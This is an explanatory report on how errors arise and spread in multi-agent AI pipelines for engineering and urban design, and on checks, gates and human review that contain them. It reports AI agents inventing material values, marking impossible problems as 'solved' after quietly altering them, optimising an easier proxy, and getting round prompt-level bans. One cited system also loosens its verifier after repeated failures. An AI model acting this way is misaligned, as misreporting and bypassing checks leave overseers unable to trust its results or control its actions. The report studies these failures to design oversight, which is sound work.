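Critics objected that he had based many of the equations on judgement instead of data, left suburbs out of the model, and drawn very little on existing urban research. An even more important objection was that people who leave the model city drop out of the calculation. The physicist Leo Kadanoff was among those who questioned whether a policy that helps one city partly by keeping poor people out would help the country as a whole. If every city adopted the policy, those people would have nowhere to go.

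Forrester replied that cheap housing without jobs traps people in poverty, and in his simulations more of the underemployed moved up into skilled work after the demolition. The feedback between housing, land and jobs is also plausible, and a planner could easily overlook it.

Forrester's method came from industry, where a manager can usually ignore a product once it has left the factory. He kept that boundary when he applied the method to a city, where it determined whose welfare counted. This political choice lies in what the equations leave out, so a design agent could check every equation in the model and find no mistake.

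### When an analogy treats a district as a defect

The comparison between streets and metals could hide a similar choice. Suppose an agent describes an old district with irregular lanes as a defect in the city's street grid. It looks up how metallurgists remove defects and finds annealing, a heat treatment that eliminates many of them. It then proposes clearing the lanes and extending the grid. Each step sounds technical, and the proposal never mentions the people who live there.

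Even in metallurgy, a defect doesn't always need to be removed. A defect in a crystal is any departure from the regular arrangement of atoms, and it may be useful. The boundaries between grains are defects, for example, but metals with smaller grains, and so more boundaries, are usually stronger. Engineers decide whether to remove defects according to what they want the metal to do. Someone who wants to remove a district because it is irregular has to assume that regularity is the goal and that it matters more than the homes, rents and friendships that would be lost.

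American planners once made a similar leap with the word "blight". It originally meant a plant disease, so it made demolition sound like a treatment. Zheng and colleagues place the country's urban renewal programme in a tradition that treated planning as a physical art and overlooked social life. In the late 1950s, Boston cleared most of its West End as a slum, displacing about 2,700 households. The sociologist Herbert Gans, who had lived there shortly before, described it as a working community with low rents and close ties between neighbours.

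A planner can expose such a choice by giving the agent the same facts with a different analogy. Jane Jacobs argued that new businesses often need old buildings because the rents are low, so the agent could describe the district as a nursery for young firms. If it now recommends protecting the lanes, the facts alone did not determine either recommendation. The planner can then ask what goal each analogy implies and whose losses it leaves out, and discuss those questions with the residents before anyone draws a new street.

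## How do errors build up over a long chain of design steps?

Small error rates add up quickly when every step has to be right. If a chain has 20 steps that are each 98% reliable, and the errors are independent, the whole chain succeeds about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). If a check after each step catches 80% of errors, and the agent fixes everything the check catches, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.4% and the whole chain succeeds about 92% of the time.

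A step's reliability here means how often it succeeds on a single attempt. This can be well below the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in several attempts. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of general agent tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 91.3% of tasks at least once in three attempts, but 75.2% in all three.

The simple calculation also assumes that errors are unrelated. The table shows what happens if errors are related in the same 20-step chain, with the same 2% error rate per step.

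| Errors and checks | Chance that all 20 steps are right |
|---|---|
| Independent errors, no checks | 67% |
| Independent errors, and a check catches 80% of them | 92% |
| The check can't see half of the errors, and catches 80% of the rest | 79% |
| No checks, but all the errors fall in the same 2% of projects | 98% |

In the last row, an agent might misread one brief in 50 and get every later step of that project wrong, while the other 49 projects are fine. Correlation between steps can therefore make a chain more reliable than in the simple calculation. Correlation between an agent and its checker makes it less reliable, as the third row shows. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) multiplies a checker's catch rate by one minus its dependence on the agent it checks. A checker with a catch rate of 80% and a dependence of 0.5 therefore catches only 40% of errors.

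### Errors that grow, cancel or get repaired

An agent's error rate also tends to rise as its context fills up. Anchan and Sen illustrate this with an agent reconciling a ledger, whose error rate rises from about 1% on the first transaction to 5% by the 22nd and 19% by the 100th. A fresh agent that starts from a short summary avoids this rise, but the summary may leave something out, which they assume causes an error in about 2% of handovers. With these illustrative numbers, one agent would complete 20 transactions without an error 57% of the time, while four agents handling five each would do so 71% of the time, even with three handovers.

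They then measured both effects on a real ledger task with one model, and predicted that handing over would help in chains of more than about 10 steps. It did help at 20, 50 and 100 steps, but they didn't test shorter chains, so the threshold of about 10 is unconfirmed. A design task would have a different threshold.

Some errors do no harm. *PDE-Agents* (Adhikari, Noorsumar and Jensen, 2026) describes agents that set up heat simulations from requests in ordinary language. In several tasks, an agent used the wrong thermal conductivity and still got the right temperatures, because the steady temperatures in a uniform plate between a hot edge and a cold edge don't depend on the plate's conductivity.

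Errors can also cancel. An agent that underestimates both the load on a beam and the strength of its steel by 10% will choose about the right beam. But if a later agent corrects only the strength estimate and resizes the beam, the new beam will be too weak.

Agents also repair many of their own mistakes. In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) used a language model to find local errors in 1,828 runs of multi-agent systems, and had people check a sample. Such errors occurred in 54.3% of successful runs and 75.2% of failed ones. Of the 1,930 errors whose outcome they could classify, agents repaired or worked around 72.2% and carried the rest forward. The agent that made the mistake was usually the one that dealt with it. Other agents without a managing role repaired only 1.4% of all the errors. Most of these runs used models from 2024 and early 2025, so current rates may differ.

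An agent seems more likely to repair an error when something looks wrong. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted faults in a chain of arithmetic steps carried out by Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a tool failed, the model did the calculation itself and recovered every time. When an instruction was ambiguous, it recovered in 30% of runs. When its context contained corrupted information, it never recovered, and retrying reproduced the error. Claude Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5 showed the same pattern for these three faults.

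Hidden faults planted at the start of a seven-step chain spoiled an average of 4.7 later steps, compared with 0.9 in a three-step chain. This is partly because the test made each step use the previous step's answer, but many design chains work the same way. In design work, a solver crash is similar to the test's failed tool, and a wrong load in the brief is similar to its corrupted context.

### A condition lost in a handover

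Suppose an agent sizes the 12-metre beam from the first section, assuming that both ends are rigidly clamped, and calculates a sag of 10 millimetres. It passes on only the dimensions and the result, "sag 10 mm, limit 48 mm". A second agent designs the connections and chooses brackets that let the ends rotate. A beam with ends that can rotate sags five times as much, so the real beam would sag 50 millimetres and exceed the limit. Each agent did its own job correctly, but the first did not tell the second that its calculation assumed clamped ends.

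Units can disappear in the same way, and this happens in human teams too. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after one team's software supplied thruster data in pound-force seconds and another team's software read them as newton-seconds.

There is good evidence that current agents drop conditions when they delegate work. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,500 runs in which agents built on models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 worked for different people or organisations. The agents frequently dropped, narrowed or broadened conditions such as price ceilings and required approvals. The scenarios covered law, commerce and software, among other fields, but not design. However, a building project has a similar structure if the architect, engineer and contractor each have their own agent.

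An agent can also copy a value correctly but use it after it has gone out of date. *ContractBench* (2026) tests whether agents correctly carry forward values they have observed. When mid-level models failed, they mostly passed on wrong values, whereas the main failure of stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, was using a value after it had expired. In a design chain, an agent could make this error by using the stiffness of a concrete mix that another agent has since changed.

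### A tentative analogy restated as fact

In the mantis shrimp example, a summary omitted the word "may" from a note that a twisted stack "may deflect cracks." That word was the only sign that nobody had tested the claim. As a result, a later agent made the panel thinner.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the later stages of a pipeline settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier stages had found any substantial evidence.

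Other agents are unlikely to catch this on their own. In all their runs, Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. Agents did occasionally redo a calculation, so they might recalculate the panel's thickness without checking whether the twist deflects cracks.

### A surrogate model exploited outside its range

A surrogate model is reliable only for designs similar to those it was trained on, but an optimiser's objective does not keep its search near them. Suppose a surrogate is trained on the strength of printed lattices that are 20% to 60% solid. In this range the struts fail by crushing, and strength is proportional to the amount of material. An agent looking for a lighter part tries a 5% solid lattice, and the surrogate predicts a quarter of the strength of the 20% lattice.

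At 5%, however, the struts are so thin that they buckle first. If buckling takes over just below 20%, strength falls with the square of the amount of material, so the 5% lattice has a sixteenth of the strength of the 20% version, and the surrogate's prediction is four times too high. The optimiser favours the 5% lattice because of this error.

A milder version happens even within the range. If 1,000 designs are equally good and the surrogate's random error is typically 5%, the top-scoring design will look about 16% better than average purely because of error. A longer search finds designs with larger errors, so more computing power can make the prediction for the chosen design less accurate. None of the multi-agent studies discussed here measured how often design agents exploit a surrogate in this way.

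### An objective replaced by one that is easier to measure

Suppose a client asks for a beam with the lowest possible carbon emissions. The agent has no emissions data but can easily calculate weight, so it minimises weight instead. It replaces a 2,400-kilogram concrete beam with a 200-kilogram aluminium one. Making the concrete beam might emit roughly 300 kilograms of carbon dioxide, while making the aluminium one might emit 2,000 kilograms or more. The report to the client shows a reduction of more than 90%, but that figure measures weight rather than emissions.

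Here the calculated weight is correct, but weight is the wrong quantity, so calculating it more accurately would not help. This differs from an exploited surrogate, which gives an inaccurate value for the right quantity.

Developers, like agents, can make this substitution. The usual success rate for simulation agents counts whether the simulation ran. By that measure, Adhikari and colleagues' system succeeded in all 50 test tasks, even when it had no reference data on materials. They considered the measure inadequate and added a score for whether the material properties were correct. The same runs averaged 0.80 out of 1 on that score.

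### Agents built on the same model agreeing on the same mistake

For example, a council might ask three agents to calculate the snow load on a school roof and plan to accept the majority answer. If the agents run on the same model, and its training data contains far more text about the previous edition of the building code than about the current one, all three could use the old figure and agree on an outdated answer.

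If three agents were each wrong 2% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be wrong only about 0.12% of the time. But if half of their errors came from gaps they share, the majority would be wrong at least 1% of the time, however many agents voted. Anchan and Sen call this the shared-failure floor. Even with a vote at every step, a 20-step chain with this floor would be at most about 82% reliable.

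*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,211 debates between agents that ended in a wrong answer. Teams that used a single model had fewer communication failures than mixed teams, but more often failed to recover from an error. The authors suggest that agents running on the same model coordinate easily but share blind spots. The study used open models, several of them small and old, and most of the tasks were questions with a known answer.

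A model that checks its own work has the same problem. Ding and colleagues report that ChemCrow's developers, who built the chemistry agent in 2023, found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell its correct results from its flawed ones.

### A missing result filled in with a plausible one

Adhikari and colleagues tested this failure directly. They invented three materials, put their properties in a database, and gave the system ten simulation tasks involving them. One material, "Pyrathane", conducts heat almost as well as copper, at 312 watts per metre-kelvin. Without access to the database, the agent made up values between 0.15 and 0.35. These are typical of an insulator and up to 2,080 times too low. All ten simulations ran, so all ten counted as successes. When the prompt included the relevant database entries, the agent used the exact values.

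One of the invented values produced a maximum temperature of 2,949 kelvin instead of 2,000. It is physically impossible for the maximum to be hotter than anything at the start of the simulation, and an engineer would probably notice the error. In another task, the highest and lowest temperatures were correct but the average was off by 21 kelvin. That error is much smaller but much harder to spot, so it is more likely to reach the next step.

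The agent in this test could not have known the true values, but it could have reported that they were missing. Agents also guess when the information is available. In *Claw-Eval*, the most common reason for repeated failure (21.9% of cases) was acting on an assumption without reading the data supplied. Shekkizhar and colleagues found a related error, in which agents said a document had not been provided without ever contacting the other agent that had it.

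### What studies of failed runs have found

The first systematic study of such failures is from 2025. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined runs of seven popular multi-agent systems with the help of six expert annotators. The resulting taxonomy, based on more than 1,600 runs, has 14 types of failure in three groups:

- **System design**, such as repeating steps or not knowing when to stop.
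- **Misalignment between agents**, such as withholding information or failing to ask for clarification.
- **Verification**, such as stopping too early or approving a wrong result.

These systems ran on older models, but later work suggests that the categories still apply. In December 2025, Cemri, Pan and colleagues applied the taxonomy to agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. Runs with Gemini 3 Flash averaged 2.6 types of failure, while runs with GPT-OSS-120B, a weaker open model, averaged 5.3, often because one small mismatch set off others. Better models may therefore have fewer cascades, at least on this task.

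*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used the same taxonomy with three models and found that incorrect verification best separated failed runs from successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, it occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. This link is partly true by definition, because an agent that declares success in a failed run has verified incorrectly.

Pitre and colleagues also emphasize what happens after the first mistake. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of both successful and failed debates, but agents held on to a mistaken view of the problem in 60% of the failed debates and only 8% of the successful ones. Many failures began in the second round, when agents first saw one another's answers and started to agree too early. Access to a search tool helped far more than any change to the team, cutting failures from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several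 facts.

The two 2026 studies of the most recent models, one by Shekkizhar and colleagues and one by Chen and colleagues, still find unchecked claims and uncorrected hidden errors. Neither study gives a failure rate for design. Shekkizhar and colleagues built their scenarios to expose failures, and Chen and colleagues planted the errors in theirs.

### Do more agents help?

More agents help when a program can score every attempt. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 agents working alone with ten teams of ten that shared notes. The agents ran on a small Qwen model and worked on 12 long tasks, from speeding up software to designing a cantilever, a beam supported at one end. Judged by the best result from each arrangement, the teams won on 10 of the 12 tasks.

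On the cantilever, a single agent averaged a score of 7.8 and a team of ten averaged 11.6, with very little variation between teams. But when the researchers took the best result from all 100 agents, the teams led by only 1.7%. In this case, collaboration mainly made good designs more consistent, and it added little for anyone who could run 100 attempts.

On the four tasks where the researchers tried enlarging a single team, a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64, and ten teams of ten scored 8% to 30% higher than the team of 100. Teams with a manager assigning the work also did worse than teams without one.

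Much of the earlier evidence for teams of agents comes from unfair comparisons. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which several agents beat a single answer from one model. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared when the single model could answer repeatedly and combine its answers. In experiments by Hyeong Kyu Choi and colleagues, for instance, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate between five agents 71.5%, and a simple vote on five separate answers 74.7%.

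*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) similarly found that a team with fixed roles had no significant advantage over a single agent with the same computing budget, and only tied with it when the team had two to three times the budget.

The kind of task explains some of the disagreement. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures with matched computing budgets. A team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which agents can divide into separate parts. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on a planning game in which each step depends on earlier ones.

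Kim and colleagues also report that errors multiplied by a factor of 17.2 in teams whose agents worked independently, compared with 4.4 in teams with a coordinator. These figures describe errors within the record of a run, not the share of tasks that failed.

A chain from material to building looks more like the planning game than the financial analysis, because the beam depends on the concrete and the storey height depends on the beam. Within one step, such as proposing crystals or shaping a bracket, many agents can work in parallel and a program can pick the best result. Choi and Jung's group of 100 agents did well on this kind of task. Adding agents along the chain probably won't bring the same gain. If the program that picks the best result is a surrogate model, more attempts also give the agents more chances to exploit its errors.

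## Which checks suit a design agent that works in many steps?

The most dependable checks for an agent that works in many steps are ones the language model can't overrule, such as unit checks, solvers and programmed building-code rules. These checks can't show whether an idea still makes sense when the agent applies it in a new field or at a new scale, so a person with the time and knowledge to reject the idea also needs to review it at those points. Having people approve every step would be slower and, judging by studies of reviewers, possibly less safe.

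Much of the evidence comes from software development. A few studies test checks on drawings, calculations or urban layouts, but none tests them on a design process that runs from material to city.

### Design gates and transfer records

A design gate is a point where work stops until a named person or an independent check approves it. Gates are most useful where an idea moves from one field or scale to another, because the conditions it depends on are often left out there. In the beam example, the first agent passed along a sag of 10 millimetres but not its assumption that the beam's ends were clamped.

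The reviewer at a gate needs something to inspect. A transfer record is a page or so that stays with the idea and contains:

- the mapping between source and target
- the known mismatches
- the range of sizes, loads and conditions in which the idea should hold
- a discriminating test, and whether anyone has done it

In the record for the panel based on the mantis shrimp, the claim that the twist deflects cracks would be marked "not tested".

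A record like this might take an hour or two to write and review. No trial seems to have tested whether such records prevent failures, but there is some indirect support. When Pradas-Gómez and colleagues prepared an aerospace company's written procedures for an agent, they found that the procedures left out steps that experienced engineers knew from practice, and these had to be written down.

The software also has to enforce the approval. According to *Guarded Commits* (2026), many companies handle approvals in a separate system, so the software running the agent can't require an approval on every route to the final action. The paper proposes storing the approval decision in the workflow itself and blocking the action if that decision is missing. It also notes that some existing tools tie an approval to a particular change but not to the evidence the reviewer saw. An engineer who approved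 a beam for one load has not approved it for another, so an approval should lapse when the evidence changes.

In *A-SAW* (2026), a workflow for software architecture documents, each document lists the roles that must sign off on it and names the agent as its author until a human expert has reviewed it.

#### Reviewing an urban layout in three stages

*Generative AI for Urban Design* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2025) divides the design of a district into stages so that experts can review each one. The system uses an image-generating model trained on maps of New York and Chicago rather than a language-model agent, but the same arrangement could work for agents.

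In the first stage, the model receives a map of the water, railways and main roads in a square 450 metres across. It also receives a written request, such as 79.2% residential land and 18% of the area covered by roads. It then draws the minor roads and land uses. A designer can choose among several versions and correct one before the model adds buildings in the second stage. After another review, the model adds details such as paths and trees in the third stage and produces an image that looks like a satellite photograph.

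The researchers compared the first two stages with a version that drew roads and buildings in one step. The table shows how closely the results followed the written request, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Feature | In stages (R²) | In one step (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Road density | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| Building heights | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Open space | 0.91 | 0.48 |

A program calculated all these scores, and no expert reviewed or corrected a layout during the comparison. The experiment supports using smaller steps, but it does not show how many mistakes expert reviews would catch.

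Some layouts contained dead-end roads, which count towards road density like any other road, so a layout could score well and still be awkward to travel through. He and colleagues acknowledge that the framework suits empty land better than existing neighbourhoods, where property rights and landowners' interests matter more.

### Tools the model cannot overrule

Some errors give no visible sign. In the aerospace test, the load data came in imperial instead of metric units, and a separate instruction required multiplying the forces in one direction by 1.04. A script that left out either the unit conversion or the multiplication would have run normally but produced wrong forces.

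The agent dealt with both in all ten runs, but ten successes in a row show only, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate is at least 74%. By the same calculation, showing a rate of at least 90% takes 29 straight successes, and 99% takes 299. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues recommend at least ten before deployment, more for critical work, and a new round of tests whenever the model, prompt, tools or documentation change.

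A program that attaches a unit to every number can stop with an error whenever a calculation mixes pounds and newtons. This check takes very little effort and doesn't rely on the agent to catch the mistake. It would not catch a missing factor of 1.04, though, because the uncorrected forces have the right units.

Solvers and code rules should also be independent of the model. Luo and colleagues check each beam's supports, loads and sag. They also test the connection to the finite-element program, because an error there would invalidate everything that follows. They fix the sag limit for each type of structure, such as 1/200 of the span for a cantilever and 1/300 for a continuous beam.

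*A Constrained Natural-Language Interface for Variational Multi-Physics Finite Element Simulations in FEniCS* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which the language model never writes solver code. Software inserts the user's specifications into templates that people wrote. If a simulation fails, the software refines the mesh or adjusts the solver by fixed rules. The system can only simulate physics for which someone has written a template.

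#### A drawing agent that cannot edit the layout

*Training-Free Agentic Computer Vision for Structural Component Detection* (Talebi-Kalaleh and Mei, 2026) applied this principle to framing plans, which show the beams and columns on one floor. The system turns a plan into a draft structural model. Ordinary software measures the lines, works out the scale from the printed dimensions, and marks the columns, beams, walls, braces and openings. Gemini 3.5 Flash then looks at the marked drawing and proposes corrections.

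The model can't change the layout itself. It has to choose from twelve operations, such as deleting a beam or adding a column at given coordinates, and software tests each proposal:

- A new beam needs a drawn line at 9 or more of 15 points along its length.
- A new column needs a column-like symbol nearby.
- One round of edits can delete at most three elements of a kind, or 40% of them if that is more.
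- The model can't overwrite a beam's size label. It can fill in a blank one only with text printed near the beam.

A second call to Gemini compares the layouts before and after the changes and can reject individual changes. If this review fails or returns a garbled answer, the system keeps the original elements.

Talebi-Kalaleh and Mei tested the system on 50 computer-generated drawings that they had not used during development.

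| Element | Share the system found | Share of its marks that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Columns | 92.2% | 99.7% |
| Beams | 88.6% | 99.0% |
| Walls | 100% | 100% |
| Braces | 100% | 100% |
| Openings | 100% | 96.4% |

The two groups of drawings with rotated wings contained 80 of the 84 missed columns. The system accepted a set of edits for 43 drawings and left the layouts of the other seven unchanged.

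In another experiment, the researchers damaged the layouts of three drawings in two ways and had the system repair each damaged layout three times. The system accepted its own repairs in all 18 trials, but only 14 were completely correct. It fixed a wrong scale every time. When elements were wrong or missing, it removed every invented mark but restored none of the six deleted beams. An engineer who receives such a draft should therefore check especially carefully for missing elements.

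The guards are also stricter about additions than deletions. A new beam needs evidence in the drawing, but the model can propose most deletions without showing that the drawing is blank there, and deletions made up 218 of the 338 accepted edits. Talebi-Kalaleh and Mei did not test the system without the guards, so nobody knows how much the guards contributed. The test drawings came from the same generator as the development drawings, and plans from real offices would probably be harder.

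### Recomputing the answer by a separate method

A second calculation can expose a programming error that the first program would repeat every time, and it can show that a problem is impossible. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, used recomputation for both purposes. They wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, one valid and one impossible in each pair, and solved every problem by two independent methods that had to agree to one part in a million. For three of the five types of problem, they also checked results with OpenSees, an established structural analysis program.

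In one problem, a beam rests on a bed that can push up on it but can't pull it down. The loads raise the left end by 3.49 millimetres, but the impossible version includes a gauge reading that shows the end 2.84 millimetres lower. GPT-6 Astra answered that it could not solve the problem. Claude Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction, set the gauge reading aside, solved the corrected problem and reported the original as "solved".

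Three recent Claude models together received 90 impossible problems and did not reject 12 of them. In all 12 answers, the model stated the flaw but still marked the problem as solved, and in 11 it had answered a corrected version. An engineer reading the whole answer would see the warning, but software that reads only the status would pass the numbers to the next step. The models had no tools in this test, and 8 of the 12 cases involved beams of this type, so the rate for design agents could be quite different.

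The agent's own tests can't replace a separate calculation. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines 249 runs in which agents submitted finite-element code that failed an independent evaluation.

Recomputation with Yang and Wang's two methods would miss a mistake in the physical assumptions, because both methods start from the same ones. The second calculation is more useful if an engineer starts from the client's brief instead of the agent's input file, because it can then also reveal a misread load. For a simple beam, this takes minutes with a textbook formula, but a whole building can require a second model.

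A provenance record makes recomputation easier because the engineer can trace a suspicious number to its inputs. The software, not the model, should write the record. Talebi-Kalaleh and Mei warn that the text in one field of their system is not independent evidence, because it mixes reasons written by the model with notes written by the software.

### Permissions and conditions for stopping

An agent can do more harm if it can order materials, start a machine, submit an application or publish a plan. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of workflows built on the automation platform n8n, found that most connect a model's output to outside actions without an explicit human step. Many check the format of the output, but a format check can miss an order for the wrong steel.

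A ban in the prompt offers limited protection. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, examines what "deny" means when an agent can find another way to do the same thing. A firmer limit is to withhold the access an agent would need to act. For example, a design agent can prepare an order without access to the purchasing account. Someone else then has to place the order, which adds a short delay.

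An agent also needs a rule for when to stop trying. Luo and colleagues' system stops after ten failed rounds and leaves the decision to the user. *EngiAgent* (2026) instead relaxes the check. After more than eight failed checks in a row, the software instructs its language-model verifier to "adopt more lenient verification standards". This can prevent the verifier from repeatedly rejecting a design over a harmless simplification, but it can also let a design pass without fixing the problems that made it fail.

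Contradictory results are another good reason to stop. Wang and colleagues say that ScienceClaw, the system that produced the comparison of streets and grain boundaries, can detect conflicting findings and merge them automatically. That may be acceptable in exploratory research, but if two calculations give different strengths for a beam, an engineer should find out why before anyone combines them.

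Reasonable conditions for stopping a design chain include missing data, a value outside the range in the transfer record, two calculations that differ by more than an agreed margin, and repeated failure of the same check. The work should also stop if a reviewer does not reply, because silence does not count as approval.

Making it easier for an agent to stop can reduce the number of valid problems it solves. Yang and Wang retested four Claude models after replacing the status "cannot solve" with "flawed", and asked them to name the defect. Opus 4.8 rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from 9, but the number of valid problems it solved fell from 24 to 19. Opus 5 also rejected all 30, up from 12, and solved slightly more valid problems. However, in three earlier runs without the new status, Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29, so a single test of such a condition can be misleading.

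### An illustration: a bone-inspired façade

The following project and all its figures are invented. A design agent plans an aluminium screen to go in front of office windows, using the pattern of spongy bone, in which many struts line up with the usual loads. The screen is half solid and half holes, so it shades the glass without weighing much. A second agent then proposes similar screens for a whole district.

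| Gate | What reviewers check | Who decides | What halts the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone to panel | The transfer record, and a comparison with a plain grid of the same weight | A façade engineer | The bone pattern bends as much as the grid |
| Panel calculation | Units, wind load, bending, and a second calculation from the brief | Solver and code rules, then the façade engineer | Bending of more than 12 mm, or calculations that differ by more than 5% |
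| Fabrication | A full-size prototype, its fixings, and daylight in the room behind it | The manufacturer's engineer and the client | A failed test, or no reply from either of them |
| Panel to district rule | Which buildings the measurements cover, and who loses daylight | Planners and then the council, after consulting the people affected | No data for some types of building |

At the first gate, the simulated bone pattern bends 20% less than the grid, so the project continues. The transfer record lists several mismatches. For example, wind can push and pull on a façade, whereas bone mostly carries body weight and the pull of muscles. The record also includes the condition that the design is valid only while the holes stay open.

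Each panel is 3 metres tall and 1.5 metres wide. A wind pressure of 1.2 kilopascals on the solid half produces a force of 2.7 kilonewtons, and the solver calculates that the panel will bend by 8 millimetres. The limit is 12 millimetres, so the panel passes every automatic check.

The façade engineer reads the condition about the holes and asks what happens when they fill with ice. The wind would then push on the whole panel, doubling the force to 5.4 kilonewtons, and the panel would bend by 16 millimetres if the ice did not stiffen it. The project halts until the agent makes the struts about 10% deeper, which reduces the bending to the limit.

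The prototype passes its tests. The agent has no access to the purchasing account, so the client places the order. The installed screens save 10 megawatt-hours of cooling a year but add 3 megawatt-hours of heating and lighting, for a net saving of 7 megawatt-hours. The second agent multiplies this by the district's 200 similar buildings and proposes a rule that it expects to save 1,400 megawatt-hours a year.

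A planner asks how many of the buildings are already in shade and learns that 80 are. Nobody has measured a screen on a shaded building, so the proposal is paused for a pilot. In the pilot, screens save only 2 megawatt-hours of cooling per shaded building and raise other energy use by 3. The rule would therefore save 760 megawatt-hours in total, a little over half of the forecast. Exempting shaded buildings would raise the saving to 840. The council still has to decide whether the saving is worth darker rooms.

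In both cases, someone prevented a mistake by asking about a condition the calculations had left out. A tired engineer with 30 other panels to approve might not have asked.

### Is a human in the loop enough?

A human reviewer is often not enough, because people tend to check less carefully after approving similar work many times. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, comments per review fell 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79.

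The agents may have improved, and the study had no direct measure of code quality. But the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most, which fits habit better than careful reassessment. Approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period.

If design reviewers behaved similarly, fatigue could make a long chain much less reliable. In the 20-step chain from the previous section, a drop in a check's catch rate from 80% to 40% would lower the chance of an error-free result from 92% to 79%.

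Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output, is a related problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably.

However, experts doing their own work seem less prone to automation bias. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found this bias and four did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while the other four all used experts on tasks from their own field. A façade engineer who is responsible for the panel may therefore be a better reviewer than these experiments suggest.

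The way a system presents its designs also affects how well people choose among them. Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025), in *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, asked 156 students to choose the best of 2, 8 or 16 AI-generated drones. The students chose best when they saw only performance figures. Adding a 3D picture generally made their choices worse and steered them towards conventional, symmetrical drones. They also chose less well when they had more options.

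This experiment somewhat favoured the numbers, because the researchers used a formula based on performance and cost to define the best drone. An experienced engineer looking at a picture might spot a real weakness that the formula ignores. Even so, a reviewer at a gate should probably study the numbers before seeing an attractive picture.

The preference for familiar shapes resembles design fixation, in which a designer gets stuck on a narrow set of ideas. According to *Inkspire* (2025), experiments have produced conflicting results on whether generative AI reduces fixation or makes it worse. A reviewer who has seen only the agent's proposals may not think of a better design outside them, so it may help if the reviewer sketches an alternative before looking at them.

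Too many requests for approval can also lead people to stop reviewing an agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request for approval was uninformative, typically showing a command but not what it would do to the files.

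Reviewers seem to do better when they have to question the work. In *Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee* (2026), a physicist working with an AI system on the design of a particle detector caught a factor-of-two error and a circular argument. The collaboration worked best when the physicist challenged each analysis and the AI revised it. One of the two engineers in the aerospace study similarly asked for one step at a time and inspected each result, while the other approved a plan and checked the finished work. Both got the correct result, but the engineer who went step by step also learned how the task worked.

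Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals, but they tested neither. A design office could also plant a few known errors and count how many its reviewers find, much as Talebi-Kalaleh and Mei did with their software.

*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) ranks checks in five levels and puts human approval at the bottom, below a language model's verdict, calling it supervision rather than a check. This ranking is reasonable for questions a program can answer, such as whether a beam sags too much. It works poorly for a district shading rule, because no program can decide whose daylight matters more.

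### Do gates remove the speed advantage?

If an agent can complete 20 design steps in an afternoon, waiting for people to review them could easily use up all the time it saves. In the second half of Yu and colleagues' data, the median wait for a review was 13.5 hours. Approving all 20 steps one after another would therefore add about 11 days, while four approval gates would add a little over two. A design office might respond faster or slower than a public software project, but the total wait would still grow with the number of gates.

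The usual approach is to match the level of review to the consequences of a mistake and how easily it can be reversed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests letting agents search and calculate freely, make recoverable changes if they notify the user, and take irreversible or high-stakes actions only after approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) adds a sensible default of sending any action that no rule covers to a person.

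This answers most of the objection, because most of a design agent's work is searches, simulations and drafts that nobody has built anything from. But the *Guide* counts sending an email as recoverable, which is doubtful if the email contains a drawing and the contractor starts cutting steel. It also suggests that developers consider removing the gate for a type of action that users always approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure instead of trust, so developers could end up removing a gate because users weren't paying attention to it.

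A decision can become harder to reverse after an agent has made it. Correcting a wrong stiffness value takes seconds in a draft, but is expensive once a factory has used it to make 400 panels. The agent doesn't need permission to enter the value, but whoever approves the panel order should see the value and the test that supports it.

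## Who is responsible for a design that an agent produced?

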